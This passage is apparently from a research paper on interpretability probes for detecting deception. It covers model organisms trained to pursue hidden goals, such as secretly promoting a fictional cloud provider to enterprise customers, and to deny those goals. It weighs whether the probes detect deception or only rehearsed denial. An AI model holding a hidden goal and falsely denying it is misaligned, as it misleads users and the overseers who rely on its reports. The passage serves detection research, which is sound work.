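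The design leaves two possible shortcuts even in the comparisons of hidden goals. The probes read the activations after a follow-up question with a prefilled "Yes" or "No" reply, and their score is the difference between the two versions. They may be measuring how improbable each reply is under the model. A baseline using only the model's probabilities for the two replies had a median AUROC of 0.913 on the eight organisms, versus 0.908 for the transformer probe. On the agents' side tasks, however, the best probe caught more than this baseline at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so the probe can't be relying on the same signal everywhere.

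The other possible shortcut is the training that created the organisms. They learned to deny their own goals but not the goals used for comparison, so a probe could respond to a trace of rehearsed denial. An eighth organism, built for the study, promotes a fictional cloud provider only to enterprise customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users, for whom they were true. This result does not show whether the probe detects deception or rehearsed denial, because the organism learned both the goal and the denial for enterprise customers only. Testing the probe on a model trained to deny a goal it does not have would help distinguish the two, since that model's denials would be rehearsed but true.
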